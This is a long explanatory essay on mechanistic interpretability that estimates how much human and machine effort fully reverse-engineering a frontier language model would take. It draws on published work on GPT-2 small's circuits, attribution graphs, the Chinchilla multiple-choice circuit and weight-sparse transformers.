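# How much work it would take to fully reverse-engineer a frontier AI model, and how much of it machines could do

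## What would a complete account of a frontier model contain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers start from the network's parameters, a very long list of numbers, and try to recover an algorithm that a person can read. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* compares this to turning a compiled program back into its source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (program text written for people to read). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, credits his colleague Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all the pieces of a neural network.

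Nobody has fully reverse-engineered a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. How much human time and computing it would take, and how much of the work machines could do, depends first on what a complete account would have to contain.

### How a transformer is built

Most of today's leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a probability for every token that might come next.

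*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens between a language model's input and output in a way that suits reverse engineering. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of language models OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text. Every layer takes its input from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream does no processing of its own and only carries information from earlier layers to later ones. After the last layer, an unembedding table converts the total into a score for each possible next token.

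The first half of a layer consists of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. For each token, a head scores that token and the ones before it, converts the scores into fractions that sum to one, and copies a mix of information from those tokens, weighted by the fractions. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If "Mrs Okafor" appeared earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of "Okafor" the next time "Mrs" appears.

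The second half is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Its formula is short:

MLP(x) = B · σ(A · x + a) + b

Here x is the rescaled content of the residual stream, A and B are tables of numbers, a and b are offsets, and σ is a simple curve that mostly suppresses negative values. Each neuron has one row of A, which determines what it responds to, and one column of B, which determines what it adds to the stream. The numbers in all these tables are the parameters, which stay fixed after training. The values the model computes as it processes a text are its activations, and these change with every input.

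### A program without source code

Developers choose the architecture and an objective, such as predicting the next token. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a programmer writes source code and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. Training produces the equivalent of a binary directly from the objective, so there was never any source code to consult or a programmer who could explain it.

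Olah had worked out the comparison in more detail the year before, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He matches the parameters to the binary, the architecture to the processor, and the activations to the computer's memory. A neuron, or a direction in activation space, corresponds to a variable. The comparison gives him some hope. No one can test a model on every possible text, because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. But a programmer who understands some code knows what it does on inputs she has never tried, because the code is a finite description. The parameters are also a finite description, though there may be hundreds of billions of them. Compiled operating systems are also very large, and Olah observes that people can often understand them eventually.

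In his 2023 talk, Olah guessed that any interesting real network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), though he added that he did not know much about reverse-engineering normal software. The comparison makes success conceivable, but we can't estimate the work from it. Olah also points out that neural networks are often much messier than computer memory, which usually has a tidy layout in which most bytes hold one thing, partly because programmers find that convenient and partly because it suits the hardware.

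### Features and superposition

A feature is the nearest thing to a variable in a network. It is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Sometimes a single neuron corresponds to a feature. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024).

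Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Olah dislikes defining features as properties that people can put into words, because a network might represent properties that people have no words for. He also rejects "any function of the input", because an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" would then count as much as "car". Bereska and Gavves define features as units that do not decompose into simpler independent factors. The choice of definition affects the amount of work because it determines how many features a complete account must list.

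Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that both pictures of cats and pictures of cars activate. The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. They summarise a toy model that shows how it can work. The toy model squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

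h = W x,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When each feature is rarely active, training can fit five of them into two dimensions, as Olah describes. The features are like five arrows spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active, its two neighbours register about 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees), and a suitable negative offset b lets ReLU remove these false readings. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together at equal strength, the same offset removes both true readings, and the feature between them appears instead. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rarely active together. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

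A sparse autoencoder is a common tool for undoing this. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, the full list of features the autoencoder has learned. In an invented example, an autoencoder with 20,000 dictionary entries might replace GPT-2 small's 768 numbers at the word "aspirin" with 40 active entries, including one for drug names and another for medical writing. The entries come without labels, so a person or a program still has to look at the texts that activate each one and decide what it stands for. Researchers also choose the dictionary's size, so it doesn't show how many features the model has.

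### Circuits, and how to check them

Features are only the variables in a model's computation. A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, Olah shows a car detector whose weights respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. These weights mean little until a researcher knows what they connect, and then they can be read as a description of how the network puts a car together from its parts.

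Researchers test whether a part of a model matters by removing or replacing its output and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies ablation to neurons that have close counterparts in other copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, and to neurons that don't. Ablating the neurons without counterparts, which are the great majority, changed the models' predictions very little. This is limited evidence that those neurons don't matter, because a part can have a backup or matter only on inputs that the test did not include.

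Faithfulness is how well a proposed circuit or explanation reproduces the model's behaviour when it replaces the model. Suppose a model gives "Obama" a probability of 90 percent after "Barack", and a researcher thinks that three attention heads are responsible. She ablates everything else. If the three heads alone still give 88 percent, the circuit is faithful on that prompt, and if they give 30 percent, something is missing. Passing this test shows that she has found the right parts, but she may still be wrong about what they do. Olah and his co-workers passed a stricter test on InceptionV1's curve detectors. Over two papers on this one family of neurons, they came to understand the circuit well enough to rewrite all of it from scratch.

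### Three meanings of "reverse-engineered"

Someone who says that a model has been reverse-engineered could have any of three products in mind.

One possible account is a labelled list of parts. For GPT-2 small, it might have a line for every neuron or for every entry in a set of dictionaries. The list would be useful for searching and monitoring, but Olah compares the pictures he uses to label neurons to variable names and says that the weights are the actual code. A label such as "car detector" does not explain how the network detects cars or what it does with the result. Labels can also omit the effects a neuron has once it is active. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish these effects from the inputs that activate the neuron, and they describe one neuron that lowers the probability of any whole number between 1700 and 2050, the range in which most years fall. A label based only on the texts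 that activate this neuron could easily miss that effect.

Another product is a set of explanations for chosen behaviours, such as how the model completes a name or why it refuses a certain request. The work ends when those behaviours have been explained. It can also lead to something larger, since Olah recommends starting with small portions of a network and growing outward from them. Its weakness is that people can only choose behaviours they already know about, and Elhage and colleagues note that developers and users routinely discover capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a large model's training.

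A complete account would explain every computation that a model performs. It would contain the model's features, the mechanisms that connect them, and tests showing that the whole reproduces the model's outputs on inputs of every kind. It would also need two thresholds that the field has not agreed on, one for how far the reconstruction may deviate from the original and one for how readable it must be. Readability matters because the parameter file is already an exact and complete description of the model, but people can't understand it. People might be able to read each line of a million-page account without any one person grasping the whole, so for a large model the account would probably look more like a database than a book. Some entries might be impossible to put into plain language. Bereska and Gavves warn that features may grow more abstract, and further from human intuition, as models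 surpass human abilities.

An estimate of effort has to be for a specific one of these products, because the work depends on different things for each. For a parts list, it is the number of entries times the effort of labelling each one. For explained behaviours, it grows with the number of behaviours on the list, which could be one or ten thousand. A complete account also has to cover interactions. Elhage and colleagues show that the residual stream creates "virtual weights", implied connections between any earlier layer and any later one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, which gives roughly 623 million implied connections between neurons in different layers. Most of them may be negligible, but a complete account would need grounds for leaving them out.

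### The scale of the job

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, according to its model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The dimensions that Gurnee and colleagues list give it 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 36,864 MLP neurons. About 57 million of the parameters are in the MLPs, 28 million in the attention heads, 39 million in the table of 50,257 vocabulary items, and just under a million in a table of positions. Gurnee and colleagues report a total of 160 million. The difference is close to the size of the vocabulary table, so they probably counted it twice, once for input and once for output.

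Such figures are mostly missing for frontier models because the laboratories that build the leading closed models do not publish their sizes, so a large open model, such as Mistral Large 4, has to stand in. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral unveiled it in preview on 6 October 2026. Whether it belongs at the frontier is debatable, but Mistral (2026) gives its total size as 1.05 trillion parameters, about 8,500 times that of GPT-2 small.

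The same documentation also gives a count of 52 billion "active" parameters, which lowers the ratio to about 420. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it has many alternative blocks, called experts, and a routing step that sends each token through only a few of them. According to Mistral, its smaller Mistral Small 4 uses 4 of 128 experts for each token. That allows more than 10 million different sets of four. Neither ratio is obviously the right one for a reverse engineer, because any single output involves only the active parameters, but a complete account has to cover all the experts and the routing between them.

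Parameter count is a poor measure of explanatory work, partly because a single parameter is often not a meaningful unit. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every weight matrix that interacts with it, would change the parameters but not the model's behaviour. Repetition also makes the work smaller than the count suggests. Olah shows that the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 rotate as the curves do, so one explanation covers every orientation.

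Superposition, by contrast, makes the job larger, because a model can represent many more features than it has neurons. Crowding in the residual stream does too. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and just as many neurons in later layers read from it. The size of the job depends on how many distinct features and mechanisms the model has, and nobody has a reliable count of either, even for GPT-2 small.

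## What have years of work on GPT-2 small explained?

GPT-2 small is public and small enough to run on a laptop, and interpretability researchers have studied it repeatedly since its release in 2019. If researchers were close to fully explaining any language model that wasn't designed to be interpretable, it would probably be this one. Most of the published work studies single behaviours in detail, though there is also a survey of all the attention heads. The best-known study is about how the model chooses between two names.

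### Choosing between two names

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how. They call the task indirect object identification (IOI), after the grammatical role of the person who receives something. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences. One way to solve the task is to list the names (Mary, John, John), cross out the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

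The attention heads do something close to this. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. Previous-token heads have already copied the first "John" into the residual stream at the word after it, "went", and the induction heads match on that copy. Both groups then write mainly the position of the first "John" into the stream, rather than the name.

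At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") pick up this position signal, along with a weaker signal for the name itself. The two signals steer three name-mover heads away from "John", so these heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its score. Two negative name-mover heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Eight backup heads take over the copying if researchers disable the name movers. With the early heads included, the circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

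Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they repeated the original run, but substituted values from the other run along one route through the model, such as the route from head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, both counted from zero) to the final scores. If "Mary" lost much of its lead over "John", the route mattered.

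That lead is normally 3.56 on the model's scoring scale. To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced all attention output from outside it with averages over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 percent of the lead.

The circuit explains less of the task than that figure might suggest. The experiments left the MLPs running, and these hold nearly half of the model's parameters. Removing one MLP at a time did little harm, except in the first layer, but removing all the later ones together made the model fail. So the MLPs do something essential that the circuit doesn't describe. The averages also preserved the grammar of each sentence, so the circuit explains why the model predicts "Mary" over "John" but not why it predicts a name at all.

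A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, scored about as well as the full one, so a high faithfulness score can't show that a circuit is complete. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether the two behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for sets of heads that would expose a difference, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87 percent of the original lead. They also list open questions, including why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

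The knowledge was of some use for finding inputs that mislead the model. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, the researchers added a sentence that repeated the other name too. The model then preferred the wrong answer 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

The size of the circuit also depends on the question researchers ask. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that can carry the answer. It tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, giving each subset the activations from a sentence with a different answer. In GPT-2 small, three heads were enough to switch the output reliably to the other sentence's answer. In five models with the same architecture but different random seeds, two were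 enough. This is compatible with a circuit of 26 heads, which also includes heads that work out the answer before others deliver it.

### Comparing years

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied a behaviour that depends on the MLPs. They gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is 33 or more. On average, the model put 81.7 percentage points more total probability on later years than on all other years.

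In the circuit Hanna and colleagues found, seven attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it to make later years more likely. MLP 8 works mainly through the other three. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after the start year, and MLP 11 does so for roughly the first fifty of them. To test the circuit, the researchers ran the rest of the model on a sentence with the start year 01. The model kept 89.5 percent of its performance.

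Most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 have almost no effect on the task. No single neuron could compare the two numbers, because each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the scores, which its activation only scales, while the correct pattern changes with the start year. Together, though, the ten most important neurons produce a rough version of "greater than".

Hanna and colleagues say it is still unclear how the MLPs arrive at the right combination. The model represents the start years in numerical order along a curve, which looked like a promising clue, but removing this structure did little damage. They can't tell whether the circuit handles numbers in a general way or works as a lookup table. The circuit also pushes the model towards later years when it shouldn't, such as after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17".

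Goodfire, an interpretability company, later tried to recover the mechanism with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the input to one MLP and learns to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones, using a few active features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a set with 589,824 features, or 16 for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small. Its token accuracy was 59 percent, which is presumably how often the substitute model picks the same next token as the original.

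Goodfire used these features to build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt about a war that began in 1711. Relevant features appeared without the laborious path patching, and some were surprising. One promotes even years after odd ones and is also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

But the overall picture was less tidy than the earlier one. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature contributes only when the start year is 11, which looks more like an entry in a table than a comparison. A third, also fairly influential, pushes towards smaller numbers. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might have given a cleaner result. The newer tool saved labour but didn't settle the question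 Hanna and colleagues had left open.

### One head on ordinary text

Each of these circuits describes what some of the model's parts do on one narrow family of sentences. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tried to explain what a single head, 10.7, does on all the text the model is likely to see. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers.

For example, given the text "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the "love" already in the text and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". The head also lowers the score of the correct answer in the name task, as a side effect of this general check on repetition.

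Part of the evidence comes straight from the weights. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, a token that the head attends to is among the ten tokens it suppresses most. For 95.7 percent, a prediction of a token draws the head's attention to that same token more than to any other. The researchers then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved on a large sample of web text:

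effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head removed)

D is the average distance between the altered predictions and the normal ones. A result of 1 would mean that copy suppression is all the head does, and 0 would mean that keeping only copy suppression is no better than removing the head. The result was 0.769. As far as McDougall and colleagues knew, no one had described the complete role of any language-model component more fully. They added that they couldn't say precisely when the head suppresses a token, or how strongly.

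The same work partly explains self-repair, the tendency of later parts to compensate when researchers remove, or ablate, an earlier one. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have nothing left to suppress, and this accounts for 39 percent of the compensation in the name task. Backup heads account for some of the rest through a different mechanism. Self-repair makes reverse-engineering harder in general because it makes ablation results less reliable.

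### A survey of every head

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) surveyed all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each of the 12 layers. Each feature an autoencoder learns is a direction that splits into 12 slices, one for each head in the layer, and the relative length of a slice shows how much that head contributes to the feature. For each head, they inspected the ten features to which it contributed most.

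Heads in layers 0 to 3 deal mostly with single words, word pairs and syntax. Those in layers 4 to 9 have increasingly abstract features, and those in the last layers have simpler ones again. The researchers estimate that at least 90 percent of the heads have several unrelated roles, so at most 14 have only one. The survey also helped explain why models have so many induction heads. Some respond mainly when several tokens in a row repeat, while others need only one repeated token.

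Kissane and colleagues judged 30 random features per layer and found 80 percent of them interpretable on average, ranging from 97 percent in layer 0 to 60 percent in layer 8. For one feature, which responds to repetitions of "board", they also scanned a million tokens for places where it should have been active but wasn't. They found 68 and checked each by hand. Most descriptions of heads rest on much quicker checks, and looking at ten features may miss some of what a head does. For instance, the survey classifies heads 5.1 and 5.5 as induction heads, while Hanna and colleagues found that both pass on the start year of a war, and both descriptions are correct but incomplete.

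### A tally

| Part or behaviour | What researchers have explained | How well it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | Roles of 26 heads | Circuit keeps 87% of the lead but fails the hardest completeness test; MLPs missing (Wang and colleagues) |
| Comparing years | Roles of 7 heads and 4 MLPs | Circuit keeps 89.5% of performance; method of comparison unknown (Hanna and colleagues) |
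| Head 10.7 | Main role on ordinary text | Accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect (McDougall and colleagues) |
| All 144 heads | Themes of the ten leading features | Human judgement, with closer checks for a few (Kissane and colleagues) |
| 36,864 MLP neurons | Ten neurons for comparing years, and scattered others such as the comma neuron | Tested one at a time or in small groups |

The two circuits involve at most 33 of the model's 144 heads. For the other 111 or more, these studies offer only the survey's brief descriptions. Head 10.7 is the only head with an explanation that has been scored on ordinary text. The neurons are less well explained than the heads, and none of this work explains a whole MLP layer.

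Recent additions are modest. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) proposes a circuit for attention sinks, the tendency of many heads to put most of their attention on the first token. The *GPT2-Small* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists several dictionaries from 2024 and further releases from 2026. These make parts of the model easier to look up but don't by themselves explain them.

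Other new papers use the old circuits as research tools. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) starts from the name and year circuits to compare GPT-2 with a compressed six-layer version. Four years on, researchers are also still finding out when GPT-2 small gets the name task wrong. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies these failures and reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent, probably because it uses a stricter test than whether the right name scores higher than the other one.

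### Why the strongest tests give a score of zero

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so the field has to use weaker ones. He means this as encouragement, because it leaves a lot of measurable progress to make.

In one test, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, and a person or language model given only that explanation predicts the feature's activations on new text. The predicted values then replace the real ones inside the model, which has to perform as well as before. A label such as "drug names" would have to be enough to predict how strongly the feature activates at "aspirin", at "tablet" and at every other word, not just in typical cases.

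The other test, called causal scrubbing, checks explanations of circuits. Such an explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given part of the model. For example, if duplicate-token heads pass on only the position of the first "John", their output could be replaced with their output from a sentence about Peter and Susan, with the names in the same places, and the model should work equally well. Testers make all the swaps that the explanation permits, throughout the model, and check whether performance drops.

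Gao gives no calculations, so his zero is an expert's summary and not a published measurement. Still, losses that compound across layers could produce such a score. Suppose the scale runs from 0, for a crude predictor that knows only the previous word, to 1, for the original model. If a reconstruction kept 80 percent of what matters in each of 12 layers, and the losses multiplied, about 7 percent would be left. The result could easily predict worse than the crude predictor, and it would then score zero. A zero on such a scale means that nobody can yet run the explanation in the model's place, even if researchers know a good deal about the model.

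The published percentages come from less strict tests. The test of the name circuit kept the original MLPs and replaced the other attention heads with averages from nearly identical sentences. Gao's team now replaces everything outside a circuit with averages over the whole range of training text, and explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The name circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each. But the team trained new models with very few connections to get these results, and Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder. He hopes for an interpretable GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2, but doesn't have one yet.

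### Is GPT-2 small a fair yardstick?

Seven years after the release of GPT-2 small, no one has fully explained even a model of its size. Pessimists can take this as evidence that fully reverse-engineering a frontier model is infeasible. In a reply to Gao's post, one commenter argues that people can't fully understand AI systems because the systems inherit much of the world's detail, and no person can hold all of it. The commenter adds that looking up the relevant part when a question comes up doesn't solve the problem, since some structure elsewhere in the model might overturn the answer. The commenter was once more hopeful about arguments that fall short of proof, but says that self-repair and negative heads make even those hard in practice. Researchers found both in GPT-2 small's name circuit.

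However, hardly anyone has tried to explain all of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues compare their work to the study of model organisms in biology, which teaches lessons that apply beyond one species. Researchers with that aim have little reason to explain the rest of the model. Gao adds that there is little incentive to publish a circuit that passes a stricter test but looks no more impressive than the last one. The most literal attempt at the whole model may be *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, in which one person sets out to reverse-engineer it by hand, starting with the first layer.

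The name circuit is now so well known that language models can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads but credits the discovery to Anthropic, when it was made at Redwood Research.

Small models may also be messier than large ones, since they have to fit more into each part, but the evidence is mixed. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, the heads that affected the choice of name seemed to behave in more complex ways. In models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, however, He and colleagues found that two or three heads were enough to carry a recalled fact. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that grouped-query attention, a newer design in which several heads share some of their parameters, produces circuits that are easier to analyze at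 scale. If so, GPT-2, which lacks this design, is a somewhat pessimistic guide to current models because of its age, not its size.

Neglect seems to explain the gaps in coverage. Few people have studied most of the heads for long, so the lack of explanations doesn't show that the heads can't be explained. Neglect is less able to explain the gaps in our understanding of the parts that did get attention. A paper on head 10.7 accounted for 76.9 percent of its effect, and two attempts to explain the greater-than MLPs, using different tools, left open how they compare numbers. An estimate that multiplies the number of parts by the time each one takes therefore has to specify how good an explanation must be, because the last quarter of an explanation may well take more work than the first three.

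## How long does it take people to explain a single mechanism?

Interpretability researchers rarely report how many hours their work took. Papers on the GPT-2 small circuits, such as the one that chooses between two names, list their authors but not how long the work took. In a few other cases, the researchers give a figure, or the credits and dates allow a rough guess. These estimates range from a few hours to more than a person-year, counted here as 1,800 hours.

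### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The curve circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has about 50,000 parameters. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that was the size of the largest circuit he and his colleagues had carefully understood.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network assembles curves from lines and edges. They then used the same ideas to write a small network by hand. When they showed both networks artificial curves of many sizes and orientations, the handmade neurons responded roughly the same way as the trained ones.

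Rotation made this much easier, because the detectors for different orientations use rotated copies of the same weights. Suppose ten curve detectors each take input from ten line detectors at different angles. That makes 100 connections, but each depends only on the angle between the two detectors, so there are ten kinds to explain. According to the summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, recurring patterns of this kind can sometimes simplify a network by an order of magnitude. A language model may have no symmetry as convenient as rotation.

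The paper has six authors, and its credits don't list the hours they worked. Olah had the earliest ideas about how the neurons work, Cammarata investigated the details, and the other four helped with techniques, figures, writing and software. The series began in March 2020 and this paper came out ten months later, but some of the research was older than the series. A rough guess consistent with these facts is one to three person-years.

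Even the explanation of this circuit was incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found additional curve detectors that no one had noticed by looking at single neurons.

### A multiple-choice circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. They looked only at how the model turns its knowledge of the right answer into the letter A, B, C or D, not at how it knows the answer. Smaller models can't do this. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 percent when it had to name the letter, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

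Finding the parts involved went fairly smoothly. The residual stream is a sum, so the researchers could calculate from a single run how much each part adds directly to the correct letter's score. Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80 percent of the positive contributions. When the researchers copied the outputs of these 45 parts from one question into a run on another question with a different answer, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question.

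Working out what the parts compute was harder. The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress the signals these heads use to pick a label down to three dimensions without hurting performance. They suspected that the three dimensions stood for "nth item in a list". When they tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the performance, so part of what the heads use must be specific to the usual letters.

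The researchers treated each MLP as a single block and didn't examine its neurons. The two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller overall effects, and no one could explain why. Most of the circuit that feeds these 45 parts still hasn't been found.

Lieberum did most of the experiments, with help from Rahtz, and János Kramár extensively redesigned the software to work on large models. The paper describes this kind of work as very labour-intensive but gives no total. Nanda, a co-author who describes himself as neither a main contributor nor a main advisor, called it a "many month manual slog" and added that the infrastructure had been a great nuisance. If "many months" means six to twelve for Lieberum, and the other six authors together spent about the same amount of time, the study took one to two person-years to produce a partial account of the last stage of one skill.

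### Reading one attribution graph

Attribution graphs take much less time, partly because each one covers only a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

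An invented example illustrates how researchers spend those hours. A model completes "The language spoken in the city with the Colosseum is" with "Italian", and a researcher wants to know whether it works out the country on the way or has memorised that "Colosseum" and "Italian" go together.

1. She chooses the prompt and the output. A graph explains a particular next token, so she needs a question with a short, definite answer.
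2. Software builds a stand-in for the model that is valid only for this prompt. It replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, the tool that Goodfire used on GPT-2 small. As *Paper of the Day*, a blog summary of the method, explains, it also freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at the values they had in the real run.
3. With those values frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and the software can calculate every arrow in the graph:

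   input to feature t = Σ (activation of source s × weight from s to t)

If a feature for Italy has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Italian" feature is 0.5, the arrow between them has a strength of 2. Anything the transcoder failed to reproduce is added to the sum as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. The software then hides the weakest nodes and arrows.
4. She labels each remaining feature by looking at other texts that activate it and at the words it promotes. A feature that looks like "Italy" might turn out to mean "southern Europe".
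5. She merges features that seem to do the same job. Five features for Italy, Rome and Italian food might become one group.
6. She follows the arrows back from "Italian" and writes down a hypothesis. For example, one path might run from "Colosseum" through the Italy group, and a weaker one straight from "Colosseum" to the answer.
7. She tests the hypothesis on the original model by turning the Italy group off, turning on a group for France, and checking whether the model now outputs "French". If it doesn't, she has probably mislabelled something and goes back to step 4.

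The free software package *circuit-tracer* computes the arrows, displays the graph for annotation and lets the user set features to new values. People still have to make the judgments in steps 4 to 6. If 60 features remain after the weak ones are hidden and each takes two minutes to label, labelling alone takes two hours.

According to Knowledge Atlas, a site of research notes that summarises the method, graphs give a satisfying insight for only about 25 percent of prompts. If a graph takes three hours and the failures take as long as the successes, each useful result takes an average of twelve hours. That average would be lower if researchers could spot hopeless graphs early.

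Some of the failures follow from how the method works. Because the software holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information about the Colosseum moved to the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head moved it. Features that suppress an output are also hard to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it shows may be artefacts of the tools.

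The hours per prompt also exclude the work of building the tools. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has 27 authors, and someone has to train a transcoder for each model before anyone can draw a graph. Some of this work is now shared. Anthropic released the software in May 2025, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, and Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

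### Training a model to be readable

Researchers need a separate graph to explain each prompt. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that this is because the general connections between transcoder features are too noisy to read. Their team at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training models with simpler connections.

Researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

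The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when the rest of the model's parts were fixed at their average outputs. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

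Gao and colleagues then interpreted three of the circuits by hand, which took roughly one researcher-day per circuit. That time included removing useless parts the program had left in and checking each description by changing activations. The easiest circuit closes a string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

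Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second applies a threshold. If the average exceeds it, the model closes two brackets. This explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model does fail on such lists, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had looked for is better evidence for the explanation than a high faithfulness score.

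The main drawback of the sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues conclude that training a frontier model this way, or using the method to interpret an existing one fully, would be infeasible. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between the two. When they switched the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

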